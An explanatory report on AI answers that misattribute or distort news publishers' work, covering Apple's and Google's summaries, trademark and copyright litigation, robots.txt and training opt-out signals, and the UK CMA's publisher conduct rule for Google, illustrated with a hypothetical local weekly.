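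People are also more likely to believe an AI answer when it cites a news outlet they trust. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK for AOP, a publishers' trade body. Over 90 percent trusted an answer when they completely trusted the source it cited, compared with about 25 percent when they had no feelings about the source and about 10 percent when they completely distrusted it. AOP uses this result to argue that AI companies owe publishers money, and the pattern may arise because some people are more trusting of everything. But if the pattern is roughly right, a false statement does the most damage when it is attributed to an outlet that readers trust.

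Both surveys record what people say they would think, but neither tracked whether readers who had seen a false answer cancelled a subscription. Most readers would never learn that the answer was false, since so few open the cited article.

### The BBC's complaint about Apple

Apple launched its AI features, including notification summaries, in the UK in December 2024. Within days, iPhones showed a summary under the BBC's name that falsely said Luigi Mangione, the man arrested over the killing of the American insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC asked Apple to fix the problem, and Apple declined to comment, according to Silicon UK's *BBC Complains To Apple Over Misleading AI-Generated Headlines*.

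Willison (2024) noted in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* that Apple's software had also shortened a New York Times alert about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested". Willison, a software developer, believed that a small model running on the phone wrote the summaries.

Apple first responded publicly on 6 January 2025, promising a software update that would make it clearer when a notification was a summary. It did not plan to suspend the feature, according to Silicon UK's *Apple To Update AI After False Headlines Reported*. By then, the feature had also produced summaries under the BBC's name with the claim that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, hours before the event took place, and the false claim that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. A clearer label would not have helped much with these errors. The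 BBC replied that some summaries "completely contradict" its reporting, according to Silicon Republic's *Apple to update AI feature after BBC issues complaint* (2025).

Later that month Apple gave way, suspending summaries for news and entertainment apps in test versions of its next software update and adding a warning that the feature could produce unexpected results, according to Engadget's *Apple pauses AI notification summaries of news alerts in latest iOS beta*.

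Apple restored the suspended news summaries in July 2025, in a test release of the next major version of the iPhone's software. They now appeared in italics, with a line attributing them to Apple Intelligence, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). Readers could turn summaries on or off by category. Only the news category had a warning in red, which AppleInsider quoted: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information."

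The public release followed that September. A month later, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* said its writer had found no reports of new controversies. He used to notice about one wrong summary a week across all his apps and could not recall any since the feature returned. This is one person's experience, and Apple has published no error rate. The BBC's complaint won a suspension of several months and a clearer label, and the summaries may have improved as a result. But only the phone's owner can use the switches Apple added, so a publisher that wants no summaries at all depends on its readers to turn them off.

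### Google's rewritten headlines

In December 2025 The Verge, a technology news site, reported that Google's Discover feed was showing some users short machine-written titles in place of publishers' headlines. Valve had not revealed a price for its new Steam Machine, but Discover gave the title "Steam Machine price revealed" to an Ars Technica article that warned readers not to expect the device to be priced like a games console.

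Publishers objected that the outlet's name stayed beside a headline its editors hadn't written, so readers who opened the article and felt cheated would blame the outlet. Readers saw the notice that AI had generated the text only if they tapped for more. Publishers also objected on commercial grounds, because editors work hard on headlines that are accurate and still make people want to read on.

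Google first called this a small design experiment. In January 2026 it told The Verge that the titles were now a feature and did well on user satisfaction. It also denied that they rewrote any one article's headline, saying that each title summed up a topic covered by several sites. That answer is weak when the title appears above a single outlet's picture and link. In March The Verge found rewritten headlines in ordinary search results as well, which Google described as a narrow test that it had not approved for wider release. Google has long replaced page titles in Search, but it usually took the new wording from the page itself or from links to it.

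By that spring Google had not offered publishers a suspension comparable to Apple's. No court or regulator had forced Apple to suspend its summaries. Those summaries contained plainly false statements about named people, which made for embarrassing screenshots, while most of Google's titles were only misleading.

### Legal claims over a name

In the United States, a publisher can sue over the misuse of its name under the Lanham Act, the federal trade mark statute. To prove trade mark infringement, it must show that it owns a valid registered mark, that the AI company used the mark in commerce without consent, and that the use is likely to confuse people about who produced, sponsored or approved the text. A claim of false designation of origin requires much the same proof but is also available for unregistered names. A court can order the company to stop if confusion is likely, but damages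 generally require evidence that people were actually confused or that the company meant to deceive them.

Only the owner of a famous trademark can claim dilution. The publisher doesn't have to prove confusion, but it must show that the general American public recognises its name and that the use is likely to make the name less distinctive or harm its reputation. In April 2025 a federal judge in New York let the Daily News and its sister papers pursue dilution claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. Their examples included an answer that credited The Denver Post with research suggesting that smoking could cure asthma. A weekly like the Courier could not bring this claim because few people outside Eastholme know its name.

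The leading ruling on confusion so far is *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, from November 2025. A group of publishers, including The Atlantic, Politico and The Guardian, sued Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, in New York, alleging that its model sometimes made up entire articles and attributed them to the publishers. The Guardian had published a piece about survivors of the Nova music festival attack in Israel returning to the site. Cohere's version, under The Guardian's name, mixed in details of a 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia.

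Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss the trade mark infringement and false designation claims against Cohere, as well as a copyright claim over summaries. Cohere relied partly on nominative fair use, which allows a company to use a name to refer to the name's owner. For example, a search engine may write "The Guardian" beside a link to a Guardian article, but the defence is harder to apply when The Guardian never wrote the article.

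At this stage the judge had to assume that the publishers' allegations were true, so she did not find that Cohere had infringed anything. The publishers still have to prove that real users are likely to be confused. Cohere can point to its warnings that the model makes mistakes and question how many of the invented articles reached anyone besides the publishers' lawyers. The BBC's figures on blame measure whom people hold responsible, so a survey that showed people the false articles and asked who wrote them would be better evidence of confusion.

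The other kinds of false attribution fit these claims less well. If an answer credits the Courier's discovery to a regional rival, *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003) is an obstacle to the Courier's claim, because the US Supreme Court held that the "origin" of goods means whoever made them, not whoever had the ideas in them. A summary of a real article may be unfairly slanted, but it still names the correct source. A rewritten headline still links to the outlet's own article, so the publisher would have to argue that readers think it approved the new wording.

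American trade mark law is also limited to use in American commerce. For an answer shown in Eastholme, the Courier would look to British trade mark law or to passing off, which protects unregistered names. For passing off, it would have to prove that its name has goodwill, that the answer misrepresented something as the Courier's, and that this caused damage or was likely to.

### What a correction request can do

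A newspaper can correct an error by changing one text and adding a note, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so there is no single text to correct. A correction request can still help if the error comes from retrieval. The AI company can refresh an outdated copy in its index, and the publisher can update its own page or clearly mark it as old. The company can also block a particular false statement or stop answering a particular question, though the block may fail when someone words the question differently.

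A correction does not reach people who have already read the false answer, and it usually can't undo what a model learned in training. The publisher will also struggle to tell whether the fix worked. If the forged-certificates claim appeared in one answer in ten, an editor who asked once after complaining would have a 90 percent chance of not seeing it even if the company had done nothing. She would need 29 answers in a row without the claim, because only by then would an unchanged system have had a 95 percent chance of repeating it at least once, assuming the answers are independent.

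A useful complaint therefore includes the exact question, the full answer, the date and the product, so in practice a reader has to send in a screenshot. Somebody then has to check the answer, and the Courier has only four reporters. Journalists in the EBU study reported that working through a single answer could take several hours.

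## Technical ways to refuse, and whether they bind anyone

Many publishers would rather keep their articles out of AI answers than ask for corrections afterwards. The tools for this range from a text file to a paywall. The text file costs almost nothing, but crawlers can ignore it. A paywall is stronger because it withholds the article from anyone who hasn't paid, though this also turns readers away.

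### Requests in robots.txt

A robots.txt file consists of groups, each of which names a crawler and lists the parts of the site it may or may not fetch. Suppose the Courier wants to refuse training but stay in ChatGPT's search answers. Its file might look like this, with notes for human readers after each # sign:

```
# OpenAI's training crawler: keep out
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

# OpenAI's search crawler: welcome everywhere
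User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

# Google: no Gemini training, no grounding in the Gemini app
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

# Proposed shared signal: no AI training, except on press releases
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-releases/

# All other crawlers: keep out of the archive
User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
```

The Courier meant to close its archive to every crawler, but this file still allows OAI-SearchBot to fetch it. A crawler that finds a group under its own name ignores the general group at the end, which is easy to overlook. The file has no group for ChatGPT-User because OpenAI might not apply it.

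The file also closes the whole site only to the AI crawlers it names. The Courier could instead refuse all crawlers in the general group and admit a few by name, such as Googlebot, Google's search crawler. That would refuse AI crawlers nobody has heard of yet, but also web archives and small search engines that the Courier might have welcomed.

Google-Extended is a token that restricts what Google may do with a page after Googlebot copies it. It has no crawler of its own, and Googlebot copies the page whether or not a publisher uses the token. According to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now*, publishers can use it to refuse training of Gemini models, including those behind Search's AI answers, and grounding in the Gemini app and in a Google service for business customers. It doesn't keep a page out of AI Overviews or AI Mode, and Google says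 it has no effect on ranking.

A publisher will find it harder to check whether Google complies than whether OpenAI does. The Courier's server log would record a visit from GPTBot, but Googlebot's visits look the same whether or not Google honours Google-Extended. *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google released a video in October 2026 explaining that robots.txt covers crawling, not how companies use the content. Google-Extended therefore limits Google's use of content only as far as Google's documentation promises.

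### The shared signal and the unfinished standard

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would honour a single instruction refusing training by all of them (the fourth group in the example). Anthropic said it had begun building support. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google intends to follow early that year, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave no date. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary. Publishers will still depend on the companies to keep their word, as Abu-Fadel (2026) noted in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*.

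Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote the specification, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. It adds no new grammar to robots.txt, but puts the name of a use where the name of a crawler would normally go. Kessler (2026), in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*, points out consequences that publishers could easily miss. Under this draft, a site that turns away every crawler with a general group has expressed no preference about training. A refusal addressed to Google-Extended doesn't apply to OpenAI or Microsoft, and the signal doesn't cover grounding.

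Google is a partial exception. If a site uses the shared signal and doesn't mention Google-Extended, Google plans to treat the site as having refused Google-Extended, which would also remove it from grounded answers in the Gemini app. A publisher can prevent this by explicitly allowing Google-Extended. But Google treats that as the more specific instruction, and Google-Extended also covers training, so the publisher would seem to be allowing the training it had just refused.

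Kelley's draft is an individual proposal, not a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has had a working group on AI preferences for nearly two years. According to IETF meeting notes, an attempt to reach consensus failed, and the group's chairs then favoured cutting the contentious terms.

Keller and Thomson's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2026) is the group's latest vocabulary. It dates from August 2026, when the group had aimed to send a finished text for publication, according to Keller and Thomson's December 2025 version. It defines only two uses, training and search, and says that even these definitions lack consensus. It also says that anyone who receives a preference "has a choice whether to follow" it.

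The draft counts a service as search only if its main purpose is to direct people to pages, and it excludes summaries, so a publisher that permits search has not permitted AI Overviews. But the draft has no category for summaries or grounding, so the publisher can't refuse them either. The group's proposed syntax also differs from Kelley's. Under IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025), a site would write "Content-Usage: train-ai=n".

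Alissa Cooper (2026), who runs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre in Washington, complained in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the four companies' announcements left out this unfinished work and the policy disputes around it. On 25 November, Nottingham (2026) opened a discussion of competition law on the group's mailing list, in *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*, so the group now has to deal with a legal problem as well as a technical one.

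### Preview limits, network blocks and paywalls

A publisher can also keep a page's text out of AI Overviews by putting the nosnippet instruction in the page's code or in the server's reply. This also removes the usual extract under the search link, so people see little more than a headline and have less reason to click.

A narrower instruction, data-nosnippet, hides only the passages the publisher marks. The Courier could mark the paragraphs naming the contractor and the schools and let Google quote the rest, but somebody would have to do this for every story. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Updates Control What You Share With Google Search Doc* that Google's current list of controls includes both instructions. The list also includes the Search generative AI control, which removes a site from Google's AI answers without affecting ordinary extracts.

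Microsoft is changing its page-level controls. Since 2023, Bing has treated two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as refusals of AI use. Kessler reports that Microsoft will stop honoring these refusals after 1 March 2027, so a publisher that added the tags and forgot about them will lose its protection. Publishers can record a temporary preference with Microsoft from 15 December 2026, and a new tag will let them refuse grounding page by page.

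A network block doesn't depend on the crawler's owner choosing to comply. Cloudflare, for example, receives requests on behalf of many websites and can turn away an AI crawler before it reaches the publisher's server. Cloudflare first has to recognise the crawler by its declared name, network address or behaviour, and a mistake can lock out real readers. It also can't block crawling for Google's AI answers without blocking crawling for ordinary search results, since both depend on Googlebot. Kessler credits Cloudflare's default settings with pushing companies that gather web data to declare each crawler's purpose, which may also help publishers that rely on robots.txt alone.

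A paywall is stronger still, provided the server withholds the text instead of sending it and covering it up. Many publishers let Googlebot read the full article anyway so that it will rank in search results, which gives Google a copy. A paywall also turns away casual readers, and a local weekly that depends on advertising may not be able to do without them.

| Tool | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost to the publisher |
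|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt rule for a training crawler | New copies for training, if the company complies | Other crawlers and older copies | Almost none |
| robots.txt rule for a search crawler | Grounding from that company's index, if it complies | Fetches that a user triggers | Visits from that company's answers |
| Google-Extended | Gemini training and grounding in the Gemini app | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Links in Gemini's answers |
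| nosnippet | Use of the page's text in AI Overviews | Training | Ordinary extracts, and probably some clicks |
| Network block | Requests from crawlers it recognises | Googlebot, unless the publisher gives up Google Search | Occasional lockouts of real readers |
| Paywall | Visitors who haven't paid | Crawlers the publisher lets in | Casual readers and advertising |

### Why refusal leaks

A robots.txt file applies only to the site that posts it. If the Courier sells its fire-door story to a regional news site that allows every crawler, GPTBot can read the story there. The Courier could require the buyer to block the same crawlers as a condition of the sale, though a paper with four reporters may not have the leverage to insist.

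AI companies can also get articles from old datasets. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the American publisher Ziff Davis alleges that the company copied its articles both directly and from existing datasets of scraped web pages. A rule against GPTBot does not affect pages that another crawler collected, perhaps years earlier.

The Courier also can't stop other outlets from rewriting its story. If a rival that allows AI crawlers rewrites it, the Courier will have lost its link in the AI's answer by blocking them, without keeping the story out of that answer.

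Some crawlers ignore the signals. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining robots.txt*, reports that 15 percent of AI fetchers in Europe did so. Their share of the copying may be quite different, since one busy crawler can fetch more pages than dozens of small ones. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, cite experiments by Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that crawlers complied less as the rules became stricter and that some kinds, including AI crawlers, rarely checked robots.txt.

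The largest AI companies say they comply with robots.txt, and OpenAI promised in October that its existing crawler controls would "continue to apply and be respected". But Ziff Davis alleges that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, copied its sites even though their robots.txt files disallowed it.

### The Ziff Davis ruling

Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, Mashable and IGN, argued that OpenAI broke section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act by ignoring its robots.txt files. Section 1201 forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim on 15 December 2025 in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

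Under the statute, a measure controls access if people need to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. A crawler can fetch a page disallowed in robots.txt without doing any of this. Stein compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn. He added that even if robots.txt were an access control, OpenAI would not have circumvented it. Circumvention means disabling a barrier, for example by decrypting a file or hacking into a computer, and OpenAI had at most disregarded a request.

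Ziff Davis relied on *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding* (2007), in which a federal court in Pennsylvania treated robots.txt as an access control. Stein distinguished that case because the file there prevented people from viewing old pages through the Wayback Machine, an online archive. The Pennsylvania court had also warned against applying its finding to robots.txt in general.

After the order, a company that ignores robots.txt can still be held liable for copyright infringement, because OpenAI's motion did not challenge the claims that the copying itself infringed. The file may even help show that the company knew the publisher objected. But Stein also dismissed an unjust enrichment claim, holding that federal copyright law displaces it, which removes one way to recover money under state law.

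The order doesn't bind other judges, and Stein ruled on Ziff Davis's own description of robots.txt as a set of instructions. Still, a publisher would struggle to describe the file any other way. A password fits the statutory definition much better because a reader must supply information to get in. A network block may also fit if a crawler has to defeat it. Ziff Davis generally publishes without a paywall.

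### The European reservation

In the European Union, a signal can change what the law allows. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text or data to find patterns and other information. Copyright owners can reserve this right, normally by machine-readable means if the work is online. A company then needs their permission or another exception. EU courts have so far treated AI training as a form of mining, according to Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), by Paul Keller, who also edits the IETF vocabulary.

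Most of the litigation is about what "machine-readable" means. In *DPG Media v. HowardsHome* (October 2024), the Amsterdam District Court required a reservation that automated systems could detect and process in practice. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, DPG's reservation addressed only "big AI bots" and did not cover the defendant's bot. The Courier's example file names only a few crawlers and companies, so it might fail for the same reason.

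The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg went further in December 2025. LAION, a German non-profit, had compiled a public dataset of over 5.85 billion image-text pairs, and the photographer Robert Kneschke sued over one of his pictures. The picture agency's terms said that visitors may not "use automated programs, applets, bots or the like", as quoted in the law firm CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*. The website's source code also contained a ban in ordinary language, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*.

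The court held that software must be able to interpret a reservation and automatically leave the content alone. The agency's wording failed that test by the standards of 2021, when LAION copied the picture. Language models can now understand such wording, so it might well protect a picture copied today. The case, *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V.*, was pending before Germany's Federal Court of Justice in July 2026.

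LAION also won under a separate exception for scientific research. Copyright owners cannot opt out of that exception, so even a valid reservation of rights may not keep an article out of a research dataset.

In October 2025, a Danish court accepted a ban on scraping in a site's published data policy. The Danish Eastern High Court reversed that decision on 12 May 2026 in *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S* and lifted the injunction against the scraper. Like the Hamburg court, it required a reservation that typical scraping software would recognise and obey. An appeal is pending.

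These rulings favour refusals in formats that crawlers already read, rather than in the prose of a website's terms, but publishers have several formats to choose from. Cloudflare's, launched in September 2025, has separate categories for training, search and AI input, and others include licence terms. The European Commission has consulted on a list of formats that providers of general-purpose AI models would have to respect. It had not yet chosen them in early September 2026, when Wham (2026), writing in *Copyright & AI* on a technology-industry advocacy site, urged it to support international standards and avoid "flawed opt-outs".

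Data protection law may also give robots.txt some weight. The European Data Protection Board published guidelines on scraping for generative AI in the summer of 2026. Zyte, which sells scraping tools, objects in *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* that the guidelines turn robots.txt into a legal barrier. But data protection law protects the people whose data appears in an article, so it would help the publisher only indirectly.

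### Who blocks, and what happened to their traffic

Fletcher (2024), cited by Zhao and Berman, found that about 48 percent of widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. In Zhao and Berman's own sample of 30 large newspaper sites, roughly 75 percent blocked one at some point, compared with less than 60 percent of the top 500 news sites and less than 10 percent of the top retailers. These figures count rules in robots.txt, so they leave out network blocks and don't show whether the crawlers followed the rules.

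Zhao and Berman, whose paper has also circulated as *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, tried to measure how blocking affected traffic. Of the 30 newspaper sites they studied, 24 began blocking AI crawlers at different times, mostly in the second half of 2023. They compared the change in each site's weekly visits with the change over the same weeks at sites that blocked later or never did. The difference is the effect of blocking if visits to both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

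In the paper's April 2026 revision, visits fell by about 7 percent within six weeks of blocking. Three sources of traffic data gave similar estimates. One was Comscore's panel of American households, which records only human browsing, so the fall probably doesn't just reflect fewer visits from crawlers. But the panel's estimate is compatible with anything from a 14 percent fall to a 2 percent rise. The results also call for caution because they changed so much between versions. The first version, in December 2025, put the loss at 23 percent of all traffic and 14 percent of human traffic.

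The sites' traffic had not been falling unusually before they blocked, and 19 of the 24 made no other change to robots.txt around that time. Both facts support Zhao and Berman's interpretation that blocking caused the fall. However, the effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and sites ranked 101 to 500 showed no fall.

Zhao and Berman suggest that AI services less often mentioned the publishers that had blocked them, so fewer people thought of visiting those publishers directly. Six weeks seems too short for this effect, because chatbots in 2023 relied heavily on earlier training, which a new robots.txt rule could not undo.

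The main analysis also ends before AI Overviews launched in the US, so it can't show what publishers lose by refusing now that so many answers draw on freshly fetched pages. The study gives a paper as small as the Courier little reason to expect a loss from blocking AI crawlers, and no reason to expect more readers.

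## The UK rule that separates AI use from search listing

Googlebot collects pages for both ordinary search results and AI answers, so the UK has regulated how Google uses a page after copying it. A rule that took effect on 3 December 2026 requires Google to let publishers withhold their content from its generative AI and forbids it from ranking them lower in ordinary results for doing so.

### Why the rule applies only to Google

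The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose a conduct requirement, a binding rule for a single company, once it has designated that company as having strategic market status. It gave Google that status in general search on 10 October 2025, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, and proposed a rule for publishers on 28 January 2026. It was concerned that publishers had too little choice over Google's use of their content in generative AI and couldn't see how Google used it, and that the AI answers did not credit them effectively.

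In March Google said it was developing an opt-out. The CMA still imposed the rule on 3 June, its first conduct requirement on any company. The rule lasts until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it.

The rule is separate from copyright, so it doesn't settle whether Google needs a publisher's permission to use an article. It also doesn't apply to other AI companies. The International Centre for Law and Economics objected that Google would need publishers' effective consent for grounding, while its rivals would only have to obey copyright law. Google made much the same complaint. But the CMA was addressing a problem that comes from Google's position in search. A publisher that dislikes OpenAI's terms can block its crawlers and lose few readers, but hardly any publisher could bear the loss of readers from blocking Googlebot.

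### What Google owes publishers

The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* sets out the binding duties, and its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* explain how the CMA expects Google to meet them. Google must let publishers refuse the use of their content for training, which here includes fine-tuning, and for grounding, both inside and outside Search. Google divides these uses between two settings.

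| Use of an article | Setting that refuses it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning of models used inside or outside Search | Google-Extended | 3 December 2026 |
| Grounding outside Search, as in the Gemini app | Google-Extended | 3 December 2026 |
| Grounding in AI Overviews and AI Mode | Search generative AI control | 3 December 2026 for directories, 3 March 2027 for single pages |

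The Courier can therefore refuse training and stay in AI Overviews, but it will then be left out of grounded answers in the Gemini app, because Google-Extended covers both training and those answers. The BBC, the Financial Times and the Guardian's owner were among those who asked for separate switches. The CMA saw no evidence that separate switches were needed to address its concerns.

Google opposed page-level choice, arguing that it would have to crawl pages repeatedly to keep up with changes and that users would get an inconsistent service. The CMA had seen no evidence of extra crawling and noted that Google already offers page-level settings for other purposes. Google then accepted that it could build the control in nine months. The Courier could use it to withhold its fire-door investigation from AI use while leaving its bus timetables available.

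The control must also be "effective and efficient", though Google told the CMA that requiring it to be automatable, interoperable or fast-acting would be disproportionate. Speed matters a great deal for news, because if a refusal takes three days to work, Thursday's story will stay in Google's answers until Sunday.

A publisher that opts out should keep its ordinary snippets, which it would lose by using the older nosnippet instruction. Google also must not maintain a ranking signal meant to demote sites that opt out. However, the CMA accepts that Google may be unable to prevent every indirect effect on ranking. A publisher whose ranking fell after opting out would struggle to tell an indirect effect from a penalty because Google has the evidence, though the CMA can use its formal powers to demand it.

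Google must tell publishers how often AI features show their content, how many people click and what the click-through rate is. It must also give them a way to recognise visits from AI features. The Courier could then use its own software to check whether those visitors stay or subscribe, instead of relying on Google's claim that their clicks are of higher quality. Google may combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Publishers wanted separate figures, but Google said that people move between the two and that separate figures would be volatile.

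The duty on attribution is looser. Google must take "reasonable steps" to credit content clearly and accurately and give readers a clear way to reach it. The CMA first proposed that Google credit any source that made a "significant contribution" to an answer, but dropped that test after Google warned that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. The CMA also dropped a requirement to publish accuracy figures, partly because readers would have no comparable figures from Google's competitors. Google must explain how it measures accuracy, but publishers still won't learn how often the answers are wrong.

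These duties cover answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. The CMA's notice does not limit the ban on penalties to the UK, because publishers feared that Google might demote them in other countries for opting out in the UK.

### The setting and the December deadline

Google began testing the Search generative AI control with some UK site owners on 3 June, the day of the decision. It honoured their choices from 17 June and offered the setting worldwide from 31 August. Owners set it in Search Console for each property, meaning a site or part of a site registered there. Google said sites that opt out would get no traffic or impressions from its AI features. The worldwide release goes further than the UK rule. A Canadian publisher can therefore opt out for its Canadian readers, but the CMA couldn't stop Google from withdrawing that choice.

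Alongside the test, Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced separate reports for Search and Discover. These counted only impressions, the number of times Google showed a link, so for six months publishers had to decide whether to opt out of AI answers without knowing how many readers those answers sent them. In June, Search Engine Journal said it was unclear whether Google would add clicks by the deadline.

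Google did so on 1 December, two days before the deadline, as Schwartz reported in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (2026). The reports now include clicks, click-through rates and groups of similar queries, but Google withholds individual queries, citing privacy. Google shows a report only to sites with enough data, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More*. This could exclude a paper as small as the Courier.

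Google has also published *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, which explains how it chooses links, how it checks answers and what publishers can do about misattribution. The page was online by 24 November, when Schwartz (2026) described it in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*.

There is less evidence that Google has met the other December duties. The new reports give only totals, so the Courier's software can't use them to recognise an individual visit from an AI answer. Google would have to provide a way to do that separately. Search Console lets owners register a directory as its own property, which may be how Google intends to offer directory-level choice. Publishers can't check from outside whether Google leaves their articles out of fine-tuning.

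The CMA's August summary, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), reported only that Google was already introducing parts of the control and some of the new data. The CMA's official page on the rule, *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), was last updated on 4 August and contains no verdict on compliance.

Publishers had asked for an independent audit at the start. The CMA decided instead to rely on an implementation plan and compliance reports from Google. The reports are due every six months in the first year, then annually if all goes well. If the CMA has doubts, it can still commission an outside report or open an investigation.

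### The first click figures

Google said on 1 December that half the sites appearing daily in its AI features had a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Early checks by outsiders were less favourable. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) compared ten sites and found that the combined rate from AI Overviews and AI Mode was less than half the rate from web search.

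Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, also found lower click-through rates in AI features on most of the websites he checked. Between the two periods he compared, AI impressions in Search rose on every site, while click-through rates fell on most. In Discover, AI features supplied a large part of most publishers' impressions but a much smaller part of their clicks. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, says other site owners reported rates that were worse than, equal to or better than those in normal search.

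These findings are too limited to refute Google's claim. Wilson-Beales warns that his sites aren't a fair sample of the web, and ten sites are too few to test a claim about half of a very large number. But Google's claim doesn't show that AI features bring publishers more readers. A link in an AI answer can have a high click-through rate even if the answer stops many other people from scrolling down to the ordinary results.

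### The Courier's decision

Suppose the Courier does get a report showing that Google's AI features displayed its links 60,000 times last month and sent it 1,500 clicks, while ordinary results sent 8,500. If it opts out, it loses those 1,500 clicks, but some of the same readers will click its ordinary link instead. It may also gain clicks from readers who now stop at the AI answer because it tells them all they want to know.

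If 40 percent of the 1,500 clicks move to the ordinary link, the Courier loses the other 900. To make up the loss, it would need 900 visits from the 58,500 times its link appeared and nobody clicked, or one visit for every 65 of those appearances.

| AI clicks that move to the ordinary link | Visits lost | Share of the 58,500 that must become visits to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,500 | 2.6% |
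| 40% | 900 | 1.5% |
| 80% | 300 | 0.5% |

The Courier can't tell which row applies to it. It also doesn't know how many of the 58,500 would become visits, which is the most important missing number. Wilson-Beales points out that Google's reports can't show how much traffic AI has displaced.

The randomised experiment on AI Overviews doesn't supply the number either, because Agarwal and Sen removed the whole summary from the page, while the Courier's opt-out would remove only the Courier's material. Google could still answer the parent's question from other sites, so she would have little reason to scroll down.

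The Courier could opt out for a month and see how its clicks change. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that tried this. The site estimated that AI features had been sending it 21 percent of its clicks, and it saw a possible rise in clicks on its regular listings. That is only one site, and such a test also picks up anything else that changed in the meantime. At a local weekly, extra traffic from a story about one big fire could hide the effect of opting out.

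Once Google provides page-level control, the Courier could run a better test by withholding a random half of its stories from AI use and comparing their search visits with those of the rest. But with a few dozen stories a month, it might need a long time to see a difference.

Google's compliance reports may provide better evidence on who has opted out, because they must include data on how publishers use each control. The CMA expects to make Google publish a summary of them or a version without confidential material.

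### Top Stories inside AI Overviews

Top Stories, the row of news headlines that Google shows for many searches about current events, now sometimes appears inside an AI Overview. Wilson-Beales cites July data on UK searches for trending news, in which a sizeable minority of the results that included Top Stories had it inside the AI Overview. He also cites a report that sites that opt out could lose this position, but Google has not confirmed this.

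If the report is right, the Courier would lose both a citation under a machine-written paragraph and a headline near the top of the page, where people look for news. The new click data may not help it estimate the loss, since Google doesn't say in its help pages whether the AI reports count clicks on Top Stories links.

The rule doesn't clearly protect a publisher's place in Top Stories when Top Stories appears inside an AI Overview. It forbids Google to disadvantage a publisher for opting out "in general search outside of search generative AI features". If Top Stories counts as part of the AI Overview around it, the ban doesn't apply there. Google could then make opting out more harmful to publishers by moving ordinary parts of the results page into the AI Overview.

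The CMA could answer that a row of publishers' own headlines involves no grounding, and the rule only requires that publishers can refuse training and grounding. Google chose to build a single setting that controls both whether a site helps ground answers and whether it appears in AI features. The CMA also says in its notes that Google should do nothing to undermine the controls. Google could reply that it moved the headlines to improve the page. That might be true, but the move would still have made the opt-out less useful.

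### When rivals stay in

Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen were among those who told the CMA that publishers might feel unable to leave AI Overviews. They argued that an opt-out would be ineffective and proposed a mandatory licensing scheme. They pointed to the EU, which gave publishers a right to refuse the use of their content or charge for it, and said unequal bargaining power had undermined that right.

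The problem is worse when rivals stay in the AI answer. Suppose 100 people ask Google about the fire doors, and only the Courier and a regional site have covered the story. If both stay in the AI answer, each gets 5 visits. If only the Courier leaves, Google answers from the regional site, which gets 8 visits while the Courier gets 2. If both leave, Google has nothing to base an answer on, and each gets 20 visits.

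So the Courier gains by leaving only if the regional site leaves too. Two newspapers might manage that, although an agreement to withdraw together could raise questions under competition law. In practice many more sites would have to leave, and a single site that stays may give Google enough for an answer. That site could be one that doesn't depend on readers, such as the council's, since the council would be glad for Google to use its press release.

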